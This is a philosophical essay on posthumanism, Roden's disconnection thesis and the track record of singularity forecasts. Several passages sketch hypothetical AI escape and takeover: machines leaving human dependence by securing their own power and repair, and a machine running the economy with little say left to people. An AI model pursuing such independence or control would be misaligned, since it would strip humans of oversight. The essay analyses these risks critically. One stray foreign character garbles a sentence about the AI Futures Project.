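Roden objects instead that Bostrom relies too much on improvement. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he grants that enhancing a capacity only means making it work better, which needn't make its owner's life better. But he thinks people could stop being human without any overall enhancement. For example, they might link their minds through a rich, wordless form of thinking and give up language. They might then lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can state, such as that snow is white, and gain an ability we have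 no concept for. His other example is the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective with great powers whose members can no longer reflect or act for themselves.

The Borg aren't really a counterexample to Bostrom, who requires only one enhanced capacity, even if the others are lost. If the collective is a single being, it easily meets that requirement. The wordless thinkers are a better counterexample, because what they gained might not fit any of his three categories.

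### The disconnection thesis

Roden's account starts from what he calls speculative posthumanism, the claim that a history of technical alteration could make descendants of present humans no longer human. Transhumanists also make the ethical claim that enhancing people would be good, which is not part of Roden's position.

He then argues that technology helped make us human. Dairy farming is his example of niche construction. Once people kept herds, those who could still digest milk sugar as adults had an advantage, so the first herders unknowingly changed their descendants' bodies. He also cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's proposal that early symbols created a social world in which a talent for learning symbols was useful, so that language and the brain shaped each other. Deacon's proposal is much harder to check than the spread of a gene for digesting milk, but the general point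 doesn't depend on it.

Today, people and the systems they have built depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people, and people couldn't multiply large numbers without numerals and methods learned from others. Together they form a network that Roden calls the Wide Human. A thing belongs to it only while it both needs the network and contributes to it. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also human in the narrow, biological sense.

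Roden defines a "wide" descendant as anything that results from a technical process started by some part of the Wide Human or by an earlier wide descendant. The ancestor can be a person, a machine or a combination. Clones, uploads, artificial organisms and AI systems all qualify, and none of them has to be human.

Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if it left the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or if it descends from something that did. Roden sometimes describes such beings as feral.

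The second half of that definition oddly counts some beings as posthuman however ordinary their lives are. If a machine that had left the network grew a baby from stored human DNA and sent it to live with a family in Leeds, the child would be posthuman by descent. The wording in Roden's *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) seems to avoid this, since it requires a posthuman to be acting outside the Wide Human now.

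Roden says nobody knows of a property that makes someone human, so we can't identify posthumans by checking who lacks it. He adds that biologists manage without one. Many of them treat a species as a population with a history, whose members interbreed, rather than as a set of things that share an essence. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar has suggested drawing the line between human and posthuman similarly, where the two groups can no longer interbreed. Roden thinks this won't work for technology, because laboratories can move genes between species and software doesn't breed. He still defines humans by membership, but bases membership on dependence on the network instead of breeding.

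### Applying the two tests

| Case | Bostrom | Roden |
|---|---|---|
| A phone in daily use | Not posthuman | Part of the Wide Human |
| A dairy cow | Not posthuman | Part of the Wide Human |
| A very fast uploaded mind that works for a bank | Posthuman | Part of the Wide Human |
| A simple machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself on the sea floor | Probably not posthuman | Posthuman |

A discarded phone no longer contributes to human life, but it would be silly to call it posthuman. Roden therefore stipulates that only agents can disconnect. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself by exploiting its surroundings. He calls the extent to which a system can do this its functional autonomy, and a discarded phone has none.

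Animals are harder to classify. A cow depends on the farmer and supplies milk, so she belongs to the network. A farm pig that escapes and lives wild has left the network and looks after itself, but technology didn't make this possible. Now suppose the pig could survive in the forest only because breeders had edited its genes. As far as I can tell, that pig is posthuman by Roden's definition. Elsewhere he speaks of *powerful* nonhuman agents, which would rule out the pig, but then he needs some measure of power, and that would bring back the kind of comparison he wanted to avoid.

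The uploaded mind has no body and may think a thousand times faster than its colleagues, but it needs electricity, chips and engineers, and the bank needs its work. It would have to get its own power stations and factories, or join other uploads who had them, before it could leave. (Whether it is the same person as the original is a separate matter.)

Present AI systems haven't left the human network either. In 2013 Roden pointed out that people had to build, maintain and power them, and this is still true of the models that now prove theorems. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* adds that language models consist of many layers of human labour, much of it badly paid. That labour made the models our descendants in Roden's wide sense, and they remain inside the network because they still need more of it.

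### Strange but connected, separate but ordinary

*The King of Weird Futures*, Utopia or Dystopia's review of Roden's later book, questions whether leaving the network has much to do with becoming strange. The reviewer expects the biggest upheaval to come from inside the Wide Human, which has the resources to turn a novelty into a transformation. The emphasis on disconnection seems to draw its appeal from cases like that of animals cut off on an island, which often evolve into something new, but technology now develops quickly and all over the world at once.

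On Roden's account, people might count as posthuman while still living much as we do. Suppose a settlement on Mars develops equipment that lets it survive without anything from Earth, and contact then ends. The settlers still argue about money and tell their children bedtime stories. If "technical alteration" covers changes to their equipment, they have left the Wide Human and are posthuman. Roden could say they took a piece of the Wide Human with them, but a colony of machines that spoke English and had learned from our books would have taken a piece too.

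The opposite case worries me more. A machine could run the world economy, decide who gets what, and keep people on to repair the cables. On this account, nothing posthuman would have happened, because the machine would still depend on humans and contribute to the network. But its dependence on people need not give them much say, just as kings' dependence on farmers did not give farmers much say.

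Roden can fairly answer that he never meant disconnection to measure danger or strangeness, since he leaves the nature of posthumans entirely open. But then disconnection is neither necessary for what Vinge called the end of the human era nor, as in the pig example, enough to bring it about.

By 2018 Roden had raised a more radical doubt about his own thesis. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can change any detail of its structure and still keep changing itself. If its mental states depend on its physical states but nobody can deduce them from those states, the agent could never tell what its next alteration would make it believe or want, so it would have no use for ideas like belief and desire. We might not recognise it as an agent, and so might not notice that it had disconnected. Roden concludes that the thesis gives us no principled way to identify a disconnection when it occurs.

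He concedes more than he needs to when he admits that such an agent may be impossible in a world like ours. For the more ordinary machines that engineers might build, useful checks include who makes the spare parts, where the energy comes from, and whether the system would keep going for ten years if every human stopped working for it.

### Judging lives we may not understand

People whose work might produce posthumans ought to ask whether the result would be good. Roden thinks they face a dilemma, a paradox of "accounting and discounting" (Roden 2011). Accounting for posthumans means weighing the value of their lives and of the world they would make, which we may be unable to do. If we discount them instead, we consider only what happens to humans and modestly enhanced humans, which seems irresponsible when our own technology would have caused the change.

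Posthumans might be clever, and they might also fall outside most ethical theories, which apply to beings who can suffer, or who can form a view of a good life and pursue it. Roden draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suggests that our sense of being a self depends on having senses and muscles in one body. A swarm of mobile units might have experiences that belonged to nobody in particular. It could be wrong to call its existence good or bad for it, because there might be no self whose life could go well.

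Bostrom accepts part of this in *Transhumanist Values*, where he compares us to chimpanzees, who can't understand human ambitions or philosophy. But he thinks we can judge the nearer cases by extending values we already hold. He cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or more, while 64% said reaching that age would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, exercise and no smoking. People seem to want more healthy life than they first admit. This makes a decent case for living to 170 in good health, but it has no bearing on the swarm.

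Roden's way out of the dilemma has three steps:

1. Nothing makes posthumans incomprehensible in principle. Since there is no human essence, no fixed boundary separates what humans can understand from what they can't.
2. Nobody can work out beforehand what a disconnection will produce. Like some other complex processes, it has to run before anyone can see the result.
3. We have an interest in judging posthumans, so we have an interest in making them, or in becoming posthuman ourselves.

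The first step is shaky because our brains could limit what we can grasp, just as chimpanzees' brains limit what they can grasp. We can recognize the chimpanzees' limits without believing in a chimpanzee essence. Roden can point to technical help, such as go-betweens who think in both human and posthuman ways, but he can't promise that anyone will be able to build them.

The third step has a bigger problem. An interest in knowing something is often only a weak reason to find out. Epidemiologists would learn a great deal by releasing a new virus, but the harm it could cause is an excellent reason not to. Roden says only that we have *an* interest, which is probably true but falls far short of justifying a decision to go ahead.

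If people can find out whether posthumans are good only by creating them, and can't undo it, the information would also come too late to help them decide whether to do so. It could still help with later decisions, so a cautious person might propose a small trial that people could stop. But a posthuman that people can switch off still depends on them, so by Roden's definition it hasn't disconnected. Making the trial safer therefore makes it less informative. Partial disconnections, which Roden allows, might reduce this problem, though each further step towards independence makes the trial harder to stop.

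Roden argues that posthumans could come from many technologies and have little in common. If so, observing one kind would help us predict more of that kind, but not the others.

Another difficulty is that if you became posthuman, you would judge the change by standards it had given you. You might be delighted with the result, but someone else who changed might regret it. Roden recognised this problem in 2018, writing that we can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the result.

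He has a good argument against the simplest appeal to caution. A precautionary principle that forbade every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, even giving up a technology, because that has uncertain effects too. A milder principle would require some evidence of harm before forbidding a technology, but he thinks that evidence will come only when a disconnection is close. Nobody watching nineteenth-century logicians, for example, could have foreseen the computer industry. *Posthuman Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees that people will probably flag the dangerous technologies too late.

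But Roden's definition suggests which abilities to flag. We may have no idea what a posthuman would value, but we know it would have to get energy, repair itself and, to last, reproduce. Engineers can watch for those abilities without first understanding the mind that has them. People can also judge much of what a disconnection would do to humans. If humans starved, that would be bad for them even if the swarm valued the result. Utopia or Dystopia makes the related suggestion that we permit only posthumans who would suffer less than we do, and raises the concern that the first ones will come out of military or corporate competition.

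### Fukuyama and a shared human nature

Roden's account does not rely on human nature, but the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, thinks that human rights depend on it. He argues that societies extended rights to women and to black people as they came to see that the supposed natural differences did not exist. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. He thinks genetic engineering could create such a division. Rich parents would be the first to buy advantages for their children, later generations would inherit them, and humanity might eventually split into something like separate species. He wants regulators to allow treatments for disease and restrict attempts to improve the species.

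Fukuyama (2004) adds in *Transhumanism* that good and bad traits are linked. Without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Changing one trait changes others, with results nobody can foresee.

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied to Fukuyama that value doesn't depend on a human essence. He points out that most people think the welfare of some animals matters at least a little, and that a conscious visitor from space wouldn't be worthless just because she came from elsewhere. This seems ethically right. Fukuyama's own view also contains a tension. He says our shared essence "dwarfs" differences in beauty and intelligence, so it isn't clear why a further difference in intelligence should cancel anybody's rights.

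The package argument may also weaken the warning about an enhanced elite. In These Times' *All Too Human* observes that if the genome really is so tangled, genetic engineers won't get far with traits like memory or competitiveness, and the elite will never appear. This doesn't quite follow, because people can fail to improve a trait and still damage it, and AI may help them untangle more of the genome than seemed likely when Fukuyama wrote.

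These replies weaken Fukuyama's political worry less than his philosophy. Bostrom shows that enhanced and unenhanced people *should* respect one another, but Fukuyama doubts that they would. Roden's idea of dependence helps explain why they might not. Workers have often won rights partly because their employers needed them. A group that could live entirely without the rest of humanity would have one less reason to bargain with it, whether or not the group's members shared our nature.

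### Hayles and the bodiless mind

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles questions an assumption behind many hopes for a posthuman future, that a mind is information and could leave its body. She traces the idea to the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, who defined information separately from whatever carries it. After that, people could easily picture information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that passes from one medium to another without loss. Turing had proposed to judge intelligence from typed answers alone. Moravec later imagined moving a person's consciousness into a computer, a scenario Hayles calls the Moravec test. She objects that thought owes its particular character to the body that does the thinking.

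She is right that Shannon's theory gives no support to uploading. It measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities, regardless of what the message means. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, no matter what the toss decides. So you can use the theory to work out how large a drive you need for a brain scan, but not whether the scan contains a mind.

Someone who expects uploads can accept all this and reply that a mind needs a physical basis, but not necessarily a biological one. The National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* quotes Chalmers, who sees no reason in principle why the physical basis of consciousness must stay inside the skull and imagines a module worn on the belt that replaces some of a person's neurons. Hayles needn't deny that machines can think. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes her more recent work, in which cognition forms a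 continuum from bacteria to AI.

Her remaining objection is that a mind in a new body would become a different sort of mind. An upload that never got hungry or tired, and kept a backup in case of accidents, would probably come to feel differently about food, work and death, even if it had started as a perfect copy. This counts against Kurzweil's confidence that people who move onto other hardware will remain human. They would still belong to the Wide Human by Roden's test, perhaps for centuries, while they grew less like anyone now alive.

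*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) takes a more demanding view of the body. It argues that a system can have experiences only if it produces and maintains its own boundary, as a living cell does, and that current AI systems don't. The argument rests on a form of idealism, the view that mind is more basic than matter, and few people who don't already accept idealism will find it convincing. If the argument were correct, an upload in a data centre would feel nothing, however human it sounded, while the crude machine repairing itself on the sea floor would meet at least one condition for having experiences.

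## How the forecasts have fared, and whether a singularity can be forecast

Neither Bostrom's nor Roden's test for a posthuman includes a date. Writers who give dates are usually predicting an earlier event, such as the first machine more intelligent than any person, and they often don't make clear what would prove them wrong.

### Vinge's thirty years

Earlier forecasts like Vinge's were wrong. Good, for instance, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for three decades, so he added a range to his "within thirty years", saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

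Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was impressive but not superhuman in Vinge's sense. A defender could say that Vinge predicted only the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and that people had those means by 2023 if scaling up the same methods later produces it. This reading makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, because in hindsight people nearly always had the means to build something some years before they built it.

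Vinge's range ends in four years. For him to be right, somebody has to build a system by then that beats people at intellectual work in general. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but METR found this autumn that they could not yet handle the most important parts of training new models by themselves. The range could easily turn out right, which would be remarkable for a forecast from 1993. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of this century, so his range ends about three years after Vinge's.

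Vinge also made a separate forecast that the post-human era would begin within months, or even days, of the breakthrough. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028 but people are still running their own affairs in 2035, that forecast will have been wrong, even though he was right about the arrival.

Vinge based his date largely on the trend in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, he reports, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, while a minority suspected the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, the fastest supercomputers matched it around 2013. As Vinge expected, the software took longer.

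Vinge's warning sign was less successful. He wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising at about that time, and someone watching for the sign in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that no singularity was coming. But chip makers kept improving performance by putting more processors side by side, which happens to suit the training of neural networks very well.

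### Kurzweil's dates and Kurzweil's score

In 2002 Kurzweil backed his 2029 forecast with a bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by that year. Under the rules, three judges each interview the machine and three humans, spending two hours with each, and the machine has to fool at least two judges. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much easier version with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

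A two-hour conversation with someone who knows what to ask is a much harder test, and building an AI that can do everything a human can is even harder. But the 2029 forecast no longer looks far-fetched, and some forecasters now expect more capable AI before then.

Kurzweil's forecast of a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045 is hard to test because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence. A fair substitute might be whether many people do most of their thinking on hardware connected to their brains. By that standard, progress is well behind his schedule, since he expects such connections in the 2030s and present implants mostly read commands meant for muscles.

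Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct. The figure comes from his own scoring in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), where he reviewed 147 predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book he wrote in the 1990s. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

Outsiders got very different results. For Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers graded 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group did a separate assessment. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a list on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as evidence for the 86%.

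| Scorer | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | For 2009, from the same book | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% | Not stated |

Much of the gap comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carried iPods in their pockets and wore hearing aids with chips in them. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. Read this way, a prediction can be literally true even if it gave readers in 1999 the wrong picture of 2009.

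Kurzweil also counts some predictions that came true late as "essentially correct", arguing that he made his predictions by decade, not by year. Yet he told Fortune that 78% were right "exactly to the year", and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying the same of the full 86%, which includes the late ones.

Kurzweil's score depends partly on how his predictions are divided. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives a score of 50%, but the sentence is wrong if it counts as one prediction. Many of the other predictions are variations on the idea that computers will get smaller and cheaper, so they tend to succeed or fail together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery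 Futurism* also complains that he is hard to score.

Kurzweil objects that critics pick out his few failures and ignore his other predictions. He has a point about the critic who listed only eight predictions, but the objection doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers worked from a full list.

Luu's 7% is the lowest figure, and *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply, disagrees with how he evaluates track records. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a forecaster is bad. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bold ones. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is far better than chance for claims this specific, and calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Armstrong's verdict seems about right, though nobody knows how well an informed rival would have done in 1999.

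Luu's more useful criticism concerns method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade, so that people's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as they aged. By Luu's figures, the actual rise was 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure was high mainly because poorer countries were catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

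A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how fast hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. For example, usable speech recognition and translation arrived roughly when he said they would, or a few years late. If the pattern holds, his date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his date for the merger, which depends on biology.

### What computers could never do

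Sceptics rarely give dates, but some say "never", and people can check that too. Adriana Braga and Robert Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, call the singularity "basically science fiction". They argue that no computer can match human intelligence because a computer has no sense of self. Without one, they say, it can have no purposes, and therefore no emotions, curiosity, imagination, humour or wisdom.

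Several of Braga and Logan's claims have held up poorly. They write that logic cannot generate new knowledge and can only find new ways to represent it. The AI systems that proved previously unknown theorems this year are strong evidence against this. Braga and Logan could reply that a proof only draws out what the axioms already contain, but that would also mean that human mathematicians have never produced new knowledge.

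They also thought a smart questioner could easily expose a machine by asking whether it had ever been in love, or what its happiest moment was. Jones and Bergen's participants were free to ask such questions, and mostly picked the machine as the human. Braga and Logan say a computer could neither recognise nor create the incongruity that makes a joke work. In a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT at least as funny as jokes by ordinary people.

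The results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, are more mixed. Braga and Logan cite the view that a computer can never have this ability. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests, but struggled to recognise social blunders. Braga and Logan also cite the view that computers' attempts at stories had been a dismal failure, which was accurate in 2017. By 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had found that readers without special expertise preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets and were slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. Readers who know poetry well might judge differently, and a good novel is much harder to write than a passable poem.

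None of this is evidence against the claim that computers feel nothing, which may be true but which nobody knows how to test. But Braga and Logan use that claim as a premise for predictions about what computers will be able to *do*, and enough of those have failed that the step from "feels nothing" to "can't do it" looks unreliable. They concede that they chose their list of essential attributes subjectively. Someone who adopts the list can keep denying that machines are intelligent whatever the machines achieve, but the denial then no longer predicts what machines will be able to do.

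Their argument that a game is a closed system with fixed rules, while life is open, has held up better. They make it in response to a program that taught itself Go in three days and then beat an earlier champion program in all 100 games. (They credit the program to OpenAI, but Google DeepMind built it.) AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and people still argue about how well it does elsewhere.

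Hubert Dreyfus, whom they cite as the earliest and harshest critic of such ambitions, was also right about the method of his day. From 1965 he argued that much human skill, such as recognising a face, is know-how that nobody can write down as formal rules, and research based on hand-written rules did run into trouble with such skills. Computers learned to recognise faces once engineers trained networks on examples instead, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant computers in general.

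In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous cases, including Dreyfus and Kurzweil, and concluded that forecasters of every kind should be less confident.

### The dates people give now

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, whereas Kurzweil's were too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have worked well to expect whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

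AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its sample is tiny and deliberately drawn from the loudest predictions. By September, the anonymous site had settled five well-known ones and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Even a forecast that misses its deadline can describe the next year better than a cautious one.

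The AI Futures Project keeps revising its forecast dates for AI milestones. One milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the群's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median date is one the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.) The update also estimated that real-world progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the year before. The group's next update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

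The November update changed the forecasts much more. After seeing the measured speed-up in research at Anthropic, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

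Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates might therefore mean that the group had been reacting too slowly, though three is hardly enough to tell. The size of the revisions is also a reason for caution, because a date that moves by a year or more within months could easily move back in the next few.

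In the same month, Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) states in its headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That is the early end of the range the experts consider possible, but a reader could easily mistake it for their best guess.

These forecasts concern different events:

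| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023, or at the outside 2005 to 2030 |
| Bostrom | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human can | 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
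| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Humans merged with machines | 2045 |

Only the last row is about people becoming something else, and no row is about anything leaving the human network, which Roden requires. Each further step also lowers the odds of the whole sequence. Suppose somebody gives an 80% chance to automated research by 2030, a 70% chance that superhuman AI then follows within five years, and a 50% chance that a posthuman transition follows within twenty more. The whole sequence then has only a 28% chance, even though no single step looks unlikely.

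Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give no date in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects, more than the machines' abilities do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, a view close to what remains of Braga and Logan's argument. They want institutions reformed and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

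Electricity is a good precedent for slow adoption. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. If AI spreads like this, the AI Futures Project could be right about what AI can do in 2027 while most people's lives in 2035 remain largely familiar. This possibility is especially important for the sociotechnological account, which locates the singularity in the whole network of people and technology, because a brilliant machine in a data centre would not by itself amount to a transition in that network.

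The precedent of electric motors is weaker where progress doesn't depend on institutions adapting. An AI company can reorganise its own research in weeks, and a firm staffed mostly by machines wouldn't need to retrain anybody. AI might also help plan the changes needed to use it, which motors couldn't do. So slow institutions probably delay the effects on hospitals and schools, but they may do little to delay the arrival of more capable machines.

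### Seeing past the horizon

There is also a logical objection to forecasting what follows the singularity. If nobody can know anything about life after it, nobody has grounds for promising immortality or abundance, or for predicting extinction.

The objection doesn't apply to forecasts of *when* a singularity will come, because those rest on evidence available beforehand, such as the price of computing or the speed of research. The dates above may be wrong, but it is coherent to forecast them. Similarly, an astronomer can calculate when a probe will fall into a black hole without being able to receive anything the probe sends from inside.

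How well anyone can forecast the aftermath of a singularity depends on how much about it we cannot know. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the event horizon argument into a short proof. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is, but by definition no person is.

This argument works, if at all, only against someone who claims to predict *every* decision. A spectator can know that Deep Blue will win without being its equal at chess, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. He cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted in rough outline even though they are so complex that nobody can find the exact result without running them. This gives some reason to doubt Roden's claim that people will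 have to let a disconnection happen before they learn anything about its results.

Bostrom had answered Vinge along these lines in 1998, in a short comment called "Singularity and Predictability". He pointed out that total unpredictability would leave people with no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell which of their actions would help. He thought several things were fairly predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, economics would help predict their behavior.

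Bostrom's main argument was that predicting the far future means asking which values the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. He reasoned that people will make the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what these beings want. The beings will be very good at getting what they want, so the world should drift towards whatever state their values rank highest. He granted that this might leave the details obscure. You could know that a machine wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe without having any idea what such a universe would look like.

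The argument's forecasts are conditional on what a powerful being wants, which is hard to predict. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a machine values its makers never intended, and engineers today can't reliably prevent such mistakes. Several powers with different values might also fight or compromise, and produce a world none of them wanted. Even the prediction about space depends on the being wanting more resources, though many goals would give it a reason to want them.

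The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what physics rules out. However clever a machine is, it presumably can't send a signal faster than light. Yampolskiy quotes a good reply, that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on the twentieth, and that we may not be the first generation to know the real laws of the universe. But physicists have tested the light-speed limit far more rigorously than anyone in the tenth century tested a claim about nature, so it seems reasonable to assume such limits hold.

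In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) answered his critics by claiming that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This claim is milder than the "opaque wall" of his earlier essay. It is quite plausible, and it allows forecasts with wide margins of error.

The objection therefore succeeds only against people who claim that nothing can be known about life after the singularity and still make promises about it. Last comes close to doing both when he calls the next level inconceivable but elsewhere describes its power supply. The objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil, who never accepted that the far side was unknowable, though his promises still need to be supported in the ordinary way.

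Growth in computing power is almost no guide to whether a singularity would bring people abundance or longer lives. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so physics allows for much greater wealth, and a sufficiently capable civilisation could presumably collect a lot of that power. Much longer lives may be possible too, since no known law of physics forbids repairing an ageing body. But whether people would get the energy and the repairs depends on what the new beings, or their owners, wanted.

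## The singularity as a belief that shapes events

People invest, protest and draft laws because of what they expect from a singularity, whether or not it ever comes. Critics have therefore studied it as a belief as well as a forecast. Some think it is a religious story in technical language, and others think it leads people to see a choice as inevitable. A sociotechnological account has to take both criticisms seriously, because people's beliefs about the future are part of the network it describes.

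### A familiar story of deliverance

Last, who expects human society to reach a new level of organisation, wrote in 2018 that the singularity resembles a much older belief. He describes Judaism, Christianity and Islam as teaching that ordinary life is lacking because people suffer and die. They hold that only a future transformation can put this right, when the soul escapes the limits of the world and lives forever with God. Singularity writers also expect a transformation, but they explain it through science and evolution.

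Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, makes the comparison in more detail and calls the singularity a "cybercultural myth". He follows the historian of religion Mircea Eliade in using "myth" to mean a story through which people reach beyond everyday life for something sacred, not simply a false story. He finds four steps in this myth, with Kurzweil as its prophet: a present world of suffering and death, an expected state of very long or endless life, technology as the way to get there, and posthuman existence at the end.

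How well the parallel works depends on whose singularity you compare:

| | Abrahamic religions | Kurzweil | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with life now | Suffering, sin and death | Disease, ageing and slow brains | No flaw that needs a cure |
| The break | The end of days | Merger with machines by 2045 | Superhuman intelligence |
| Who brings it about | God | Inventors, with evolution behind them | Rivals who can't afford to stop |
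| Deliverance from death | Resurrection or eternal life | Repaired bodies and backed-up minds | Perhaps, but not as a separate self |

Kurzweil fits nearly every row, while Vinge fits little beyond the sudden break. Heylighen makes the religious comparison himself, titling a paper *Return to Eden?* and describing the global brain with the attributes of God. Veitas and Weinbaum fit worst, because they describe a process more than two million years old that has no sudden break and does not promise eternal life.

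Mareš also borrows the anthropologist Victor Turner's idea of liminality, the middle stage of a rite, when a person has lost one status and not yet gained the next. A boy in an initiation rite is no longer a child and not yet a man, and humanity on the edge of the singularity is supposed to be in the same position. Unlike the boy, though, humanity has no elders who have been through the change and can say what comes next.

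The story also has a second ending. Mareš calls the good ending "AI paradise" and the bad one "cyber-apocalypse", and thinks that each makes the other more convincing. Yudkowsky has told both. In 1996 he called reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life", and in 2025 he and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and that the world should stop building it. Mareš expects the truth to lie between the two, but the existence of two extreme stories doesn't make a middle outcome the most likely. After a dangerous operation, for example, a patient may well recover fully or die rather than recover partially.

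### Promethean, spontaneous and scalar futures

The religious comparison makes singularity writers look more alike than they are. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American sources since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, and found three posthuman futures that differ in who or what makes history. History is made by individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves in the Promethean future, by markets that organise scattered knowledge in the spontaneous one, and by a rational adding-up of everybody's interests over the long term in the scalar one.

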